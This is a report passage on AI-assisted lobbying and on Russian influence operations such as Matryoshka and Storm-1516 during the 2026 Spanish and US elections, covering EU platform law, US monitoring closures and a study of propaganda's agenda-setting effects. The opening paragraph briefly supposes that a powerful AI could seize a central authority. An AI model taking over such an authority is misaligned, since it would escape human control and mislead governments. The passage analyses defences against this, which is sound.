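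Buterin prefers defences that make potential victims harder to harm over defences that rely on a central authority to hunt down attackers, because a powerful AI could take over that authority. The same reasoning supports letting ministries, opposition parties and courts choose different analysis tools. This would be less convenient than approving a single tool, but an attacker who compromised one tool could not mislead the whole government.

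### AI-assisted lobbying

Lobbyists influence legislators openly and legally, so they do not have to impersonate an official or compromise an adviser. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, describe how AI could make lobbyists more effective. It could write newspaper articles and comments on proposed regulations, find the members of Congress with the most influence over a bill, and estimate the smallest donation likely to change a committee member's vote. It could also work in all fifty states at once, whereas a human lobbyist tends to concentrate on one.

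When the essay appeared, much of this was hypothetical. An AI had written a letter to the *New York Times* opposing AI regulation, and at least one group of researchers was testing software that found bills affecting a particular interest and argued for them. Persuasive text has since become much easier to produce, but money and personal access have not become much easier to get, which is why readers of the essay disagreed about who would benefit. One suggested that AI would give private citizens the powers of a lobbying firm. Another replied that AI could supply the firm's eloquence but not its resources.

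Schneier and Sanders argue that legislators' offices should not rely on discarding messages that look AI-generated or on demanding proof of identity from everyone who writes. Detectors make mistakes, and many genuine constituents use AI to translate a letter or express themselves more clearly. Identity checks may have some value, but they don't reduce the influence of organisations that are already powerful, because a company's lobbyist can easily prove that they are a real person.

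One proposal is to counter AI lobbying with reforms that apply to all lobbying. Limits on campaign donations would make politicians less dependent on a few rich donors. Stricter disclosure rules would show who was paying for a lobbying campaign, and higher penalties would deter organisations from using AI to impersonate constituents. These reforms address the source of lobbyists' power, but people who benefit from the present rules oppose them, and a foreign operation that hides its identity could ignore them.

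### Keeping officials in contact with citizens

Every filter between officials and the public also gives power to whoever runs it. With or without AI, a chief of staff who wants a policy to succeed may pass on the friendly letters and hold back the hostile ones. Influence can also enter through the government's own statements, as when the operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare texts for the president's spokesperson.

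AI may widen the distance between politicians and voters even when nobody intends to deceive. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* mentions that a candidate for the leadership of Canada's New Democratic Party, or his staff, used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions on Reddit. If constituents also write with AI and a politician's office uses AI to summarise their letters, the politician can receive and answer thousands of messages without learning what any particular voter thinks.

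Schneier and Sanders therefore give priority to making it easier for people to take part in person. They suggest paid leave for attending town meetings and testifying before a legislature, along with childcare and accessible buildings. Face-to-face conversations are hard to fake and hard to repeat at scale, and an official who knows some constituents personally can compare a sudden flood of emails with what those constituents have said.

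Meetings can reach only a small share of residents, though. A legislator who held short meetings with ten residents a day on 100 days a year would meet 1,000 people, or 0.14% of a district of 700,000. If anyone could book a meeting, organised groups would take many of the places. Inviting residents at random would make that harder, just as X's random choice of raters makes it harder for organised groups to dominate Community Notes.

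## Defences in the November 2026 elections in Spain and the United States

Russian operations targeted both the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and the Spanish general election of 29 November. In Spain, EU law required large platforms to reduce risks to the vote, but the national regulator lacked the power to press them to comply. The American government had closed most of its offices that watched for foreign propaganda, leaving the work largely to universities, companies and journalists. Two elections are too few to show which arrangement protected voters better. A study of earlier Russian stories about Ukraine's president gives clearer evidence of what such propaganda can achieve. In the week they were released, the stories made up almost 8% of the conversation about him on X.

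### What EU law requires of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules require services with more than 45 million active users in the EU to reduce risks to elections while safeguarding freedom of expression (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission publishes guidelines under the DSA for the mitigation of systemic risks*). The companies assess the risks and choose the measures themselves, but the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they break the law.

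The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend measures but do not impose them. For example, they advise platforms to have enough staff for each election and to plan for AI-generated content. They also advise platforms to review how well their measures worked after the vote and publish a version of the review for public comment, according to EUbusiness.

Spain voted while the Commission was revising these guidelines. *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* describes proposed new measures on AI, recommendation systems and the protection of candidates. The consultation closed on 23 November, six days before the vote. Adoption was expected at the end of the year, according to the European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026). National regulators on the board were still discussing a protocol for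 handling incidents.

Self-assessment is a weak point of the system, because a company that overlooks a risk will not plan for it. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* examines elections in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025. It concludes that outsiders still know too little about what happens on platforms around elections to judge whether the companies' measures are enough.

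### Fake newspaper videos and claims of fraud in Spain

The best-documented Russian interference in Spain came from Matryoshka, a network of bots that impersonates news organisations. Maldita.es' *La operación rusa ‘Matrioska’ lanza una campaña para interferir en las elecciones* (2026) describes videos on X that copied the style and typeface of *El País* and *El Mundo*. Another post falsely cited *The Economist* as saying that Spain could save its economy by leaving the EU. The bots also posted that elections could not solve the housing crisis, that Spain should lift its sanctions on Russia, and that Catalonia should seek independence.

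Matryoshka's bots often ask journalists and fact-checkers to verify the fakes. This wastes their time, and a published correction may spread the fake to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

The warning came from Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, which passed its findings to Maldita.es and The Insider. By 11 November, X had removed several of the posts and suspended some of the accounts for breaking its rules. X might have done this even without the DSA, and the removals do not show how many Spanish voters had already watched the videos.

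Claims of electoral fraud were probably a larger problem. They made up a quarter of the disinformation that an alliance of Spanish fact-checkers debunked around the election, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). The fact-checker Newtral found fraud claims in a fifth of nearly 1,200 election videos on TikTok, and such claims surged in the final week. These figures depend on which posts the fact-checkers chose to examine, so they do not show how common fraud claims were in what voters saw.

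The fact-checkers had limited official support. Each EU country has a national coordinator for the DSA, but Spain's lacked the power to make platforms act. France's regulator, Arcom, had more authority and formally ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block the accounts of Russian media under EU sanctions, after the companies had ignored its earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money.

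The Spanish government's most forceful move against a platform that month was to call for a temporary suspension of TikTok. The call came after Maldita.es found child sexual abuse material there, and was unrelated to propaganda. Prosecutors also took the company to court. The 18 November edition of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* notes that EU rules were an obstacle to a national ban.

### The American retreat from monitoring

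The United States has no equivalent of the DSA's election rules. Until recently it relied on federal offices that tracked foreign propaganda, warned the public and shared information with platforms. Four of these offices lost most or all of this role between December 2024 and August 2025.

| Body | Earlier role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Tracked foreign propaganda aimed at other countries | Closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate; the department closed its successor in April 2025 |
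| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated covert foreign influence and warned platforms | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Election misinformation team, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Answered false claims about voting | The agency put its staff on leave in February 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments | The director announced in August 2025 that she would wind it down and move its core functions elsewhere |

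During the 2024 campaign, a video showed a supposed Haitian immigrant boasting of voting several times in Georgia. On 1 November, four days before the election, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency and the intelligence director's office jointly announced that Russian operatives had made it, so voters had an official attribution while the video was still spreading.

By 2026 much of this work had fallen to university groups, such as the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, and to companies such as Graphika. Platforms could still act voluntarily, as X did against suspected Chinese accounts in August. The FBI still warned voters about scammers who cloned candidates' voices.

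Private researchers can do some of this work well. When viral posts claimed that strikes on Yandex's data centres had silenced Russian bots, Graphika could check because it already tracked the relevant political communities. Posts by accounts around Germany's AfD had fallen by 4% from the previous Sunday, but in earlier weeks they had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. The chart most often cited as proof mainly measured Yandex's web-indexing software. Six of the viral posts had already drawn 6.3 million views.

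But private researchers cannot read intercepted messages or compel a platform to hand over records, and their funding is less secure. In its *Annual Report 2025-2026*, Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media reports growing barriers to data, difficulty raising money and attacks on researchers for their work.

### The free-speech dispute

The Trump administration justified the retreat as a defence of free speech. In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump accused the previous government of using the fight against misinformation to suppress opinions it disliked. Critics of the federal offices argue that a company which fears regulation may treat a request from the FBI as an order. Officials could then get lawful posts removed without a new law or a judge's approval.

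Officials and platforms can also be wrong about what is foreign. In October 2020, after months of FBI warnings that foreign hackers might leak stolen material, Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about files from Hunter Biden's laptop. News organisations later authenticated some of the files, and Twitter's chief executive called the decision a mistake.

The US Supreme Court did not settle how much officials may pressure platforms to restrict posts when it decided *Murthy v. Missouri* in 2024. It held, by six votes to three, that the two states and five individuals lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that government pressure caused particular restrictions on their posts.

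Defenders of the federal offices reply that the government can monitor propaganda without removing anything. The announcement about the Georgia video left platforms to decide whether to delete the clip and voters to decide what to make of it. Platforms can also still restrict speech after the government withdraws. The 4 November edition of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* reports that Meta suspended a Florida Senate candidate's Latino outreach page during a get-out-the-vote rally. Automated systems also kept accounts organising "No Kings: Vote Early" protests from reaching their followers.

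The reply is convincing for public warnings but much weaker for private requests to delete posts. A government could keep issuing warnings and either stop making such requests or publish each one. It should also publish the evidence behind each warning, as with official prebunks.

The DSA has drawn similar criticism. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in 2025 that it pushes companies to censor lawful speech, including speech by Americans. Unlike secret requests from officials, the law requires platforms to explain removals and let users appeal. However, "risks to elections" is vague, and a company may remove lawful posts to avoid a large fine.

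### How Storm-1516 launders a story

Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that passes off invented stories as news. Researchers call the method narrative laundering, because it hides where a story came from much as money laundering hides the source of cash. A story from 2023 about Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, shows the steps:

1. **Fabrication.** The operation invented a claim that Zelenska had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery in New York and had a sales employee fired.
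2. **Planting.** A throwaway account or a paid stranger posing as a witness publishes the claim, usually in a video. In this case a woman posed as the dismissed employee.
3. **Layering.** More respectable-looking sources repeat it. The Nigerian news site *The Nation* carried the Cartier story, according to Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*. The operation also uses fake news sites, Russian state media and, above all, paid influencers.
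4. **Integration.** Real people who find the story believable share it without knowing its origin.

This route avoids several defences aimed at fake accounts. The French government agency Viginum examined 77 of the operation's stories and found no widespread use of bots to promote them. The influencers are real people with real followers, so they could pass any check that they are human.

AI makes fake material easier to produce. Researchers at Clemson examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly, a website in a Russian-backed network. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the site's output doubled after its operators adopted AI tools, and that its articles were no less persuasive.

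In the two weeks before the midterms, the Russian influence operation Storm-1516 released fake videos accusing three Democratic Senate candidates of sexual assault or violence. The fullest account is *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) by YAC News, an openly campaigning site that links to research by Graphika and others. The videos about James Talarico of Texas used the name and likeness of a real former pupil. The videos about Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Troy Jackson of Maine added synthetic voices to genuine local news broadcasts.

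The former pupil and both television stations said the claims were false. Their denials helped expose the fakes but do not show how many voters had seen them. YAC News adds that nobody has published evidence linking Storm-1516 to Trump's campaign or to Republican organisations.

### From X to Google searches

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured what happened after Storm-1516 released 11 false stories between July 2023 and December 2024. Each accused President Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife of buying luxuries, such as yachts, a vineyard or a Bugatti. The researchers chose stories with distinctive words so that they could follow each one by counting posts. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before Storm-1516 did, so the researchers could count posts that contained both names.

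For each story, they compared the four weeks before its release with the release week and the four weeks after it. The effect in a given week is:

effect = average share in that week − average share in the four weeks before release

They calculated this for posts on X that used a story's keywords, posts that accused Zelenskyy of corruption, whatever the wording, and Google searches that used the keywords. For the second measure, they used a language model to classify a random sample of 40,000 posts.

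| Share of posts or searches about Zelenskyy | Before release | Release week | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 | +1.6 (within chance) |
| Posts alleging corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | −0.6 (within chance) | −0.6 (within chance) |
| Google searches with a story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 | +0.8 |

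X users posted about Zelenskyy roughly 75,000 times a day, or 525,000 times a week. An extra 7.6% in an average week is therefore about 40,000 posts.

The share of posts alleging corruption would not have risen if the stories had only replaced other allegations, or if most people had mentioned the stories to debunk them. Two people checked 299 posts and agreed with 87% of the model's corruption labels, but the model had missed 42% of the posts they considered allegations.

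Each burst was short, but the operation kept producing new ones. An extra 6.8 points in 11 of the study's 78 weeks raises the average by about 1 point (11 × 6.8 / 78), which is roughly a tenth more talk of corruption than before. Warren and colleagues suggest that the operation could have influenced 7% to 10% of discussion of its targeted topics throughout the period if its other stories were as effective. That is a big assumption, since stories about yachts and Bugattis may be unusually memorable.

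The study had no control group, and Storm-1516 chose when to release its stories. If it released them when Ukrainian corruption was already in the news, allegations might have increased anyway. This is less of a concern for the keyword results, because few people would have connected Zelenskyy with a Bugatti without the story. Fake accounts are an unlikely explanation for the effects on X, which were similar or larger when the researchers excluded the fifth of users with the fewest followers. The rise in Google searches suggests that real people were curious, though some may have been checking whether the story was false.

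Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly. Yet posts supporting the corruption claims outnumbered posts debunking them by more than 27 to 1, and the debunking posts made up less than 0.4% of all posts about Zelenskyy. The fact-checks may still have helped the people who read them, but they did not stop the stories from drawing attention.

### Success without persuasion

Earlier studies of Russian propaganda on Twitter found no change in political attitudes or votes. They compared people who had seen the propaganda with similar people who had not, which can miss effects that spread through conversation. Suppose a false story shifts attitudes by 2 points among people who see the original post and by 1.5 points among everyone else, who hear it from friends. The comparison would show an effect of only 0.5 points.

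Propaganda may also work by changing what people discuss, even if it changes no one's mind. Jackson and Hendrix quote Linvill as arguing that this can sometimes be just as powerful. Politicians judge what voters care about partly from what people discuss, and Warren and colleagues cite research showing that American legislators on Twitter followed the public's choice of topics more than they led it. If a false story makes legislators think corruption is their supporters' main concern about Ukraine, they may become less willing to vote for aid.

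Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. The story gave her an argument, but this doesn't prove that it affected her vote, because she already opposed the aid.

Researchers who measure only attitudes could therefore misjudge a defence. A correction might persuade everyone that a story is false but keep them talking about it for another week. Quizzes like those used to test the EU prebunking videos would not detect this either. A fuller test would also measure how much of the public conversation a false story occupies, and for how long. That measure can overstate the harm, because a story can dominate conversation for a week without affecting any decision.

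### Comparing the two elections

If Spain's election turned out to have suffered less interference than the American midterms, the difference would be hard to attribute to the DSA or the American closures, because the countries also differ in language, voting system and importance to Russia, and they faced different operations. Matryoshka flooded X with imitations of newspapers, while Storm-1516 made personal accusations against a few candidates in close races.

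Monitoring also affects how much interference becomes public. If ten operations target each of two countries, and one country finds eight while the other finds three, the country with weaker monitoring will look safer.

Finding no effect on voters would not prove that there was none. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily miss a half-point shift that decided a close Senate race.

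Researchers could learn more by comparing false stories that a platform labelled or removed within an hour with similar stories from the same election that it acted on only after a day. If the platform chose at random which stories to treat faster, the difference in how far the two groups spread would show the effect of speed. This would require the platform's cooperation and detailed records of who saw each post. The DSA gives approved researchers a legal route to data from large platforms, whereas American researchers mostly depend on what the companies choose to share.
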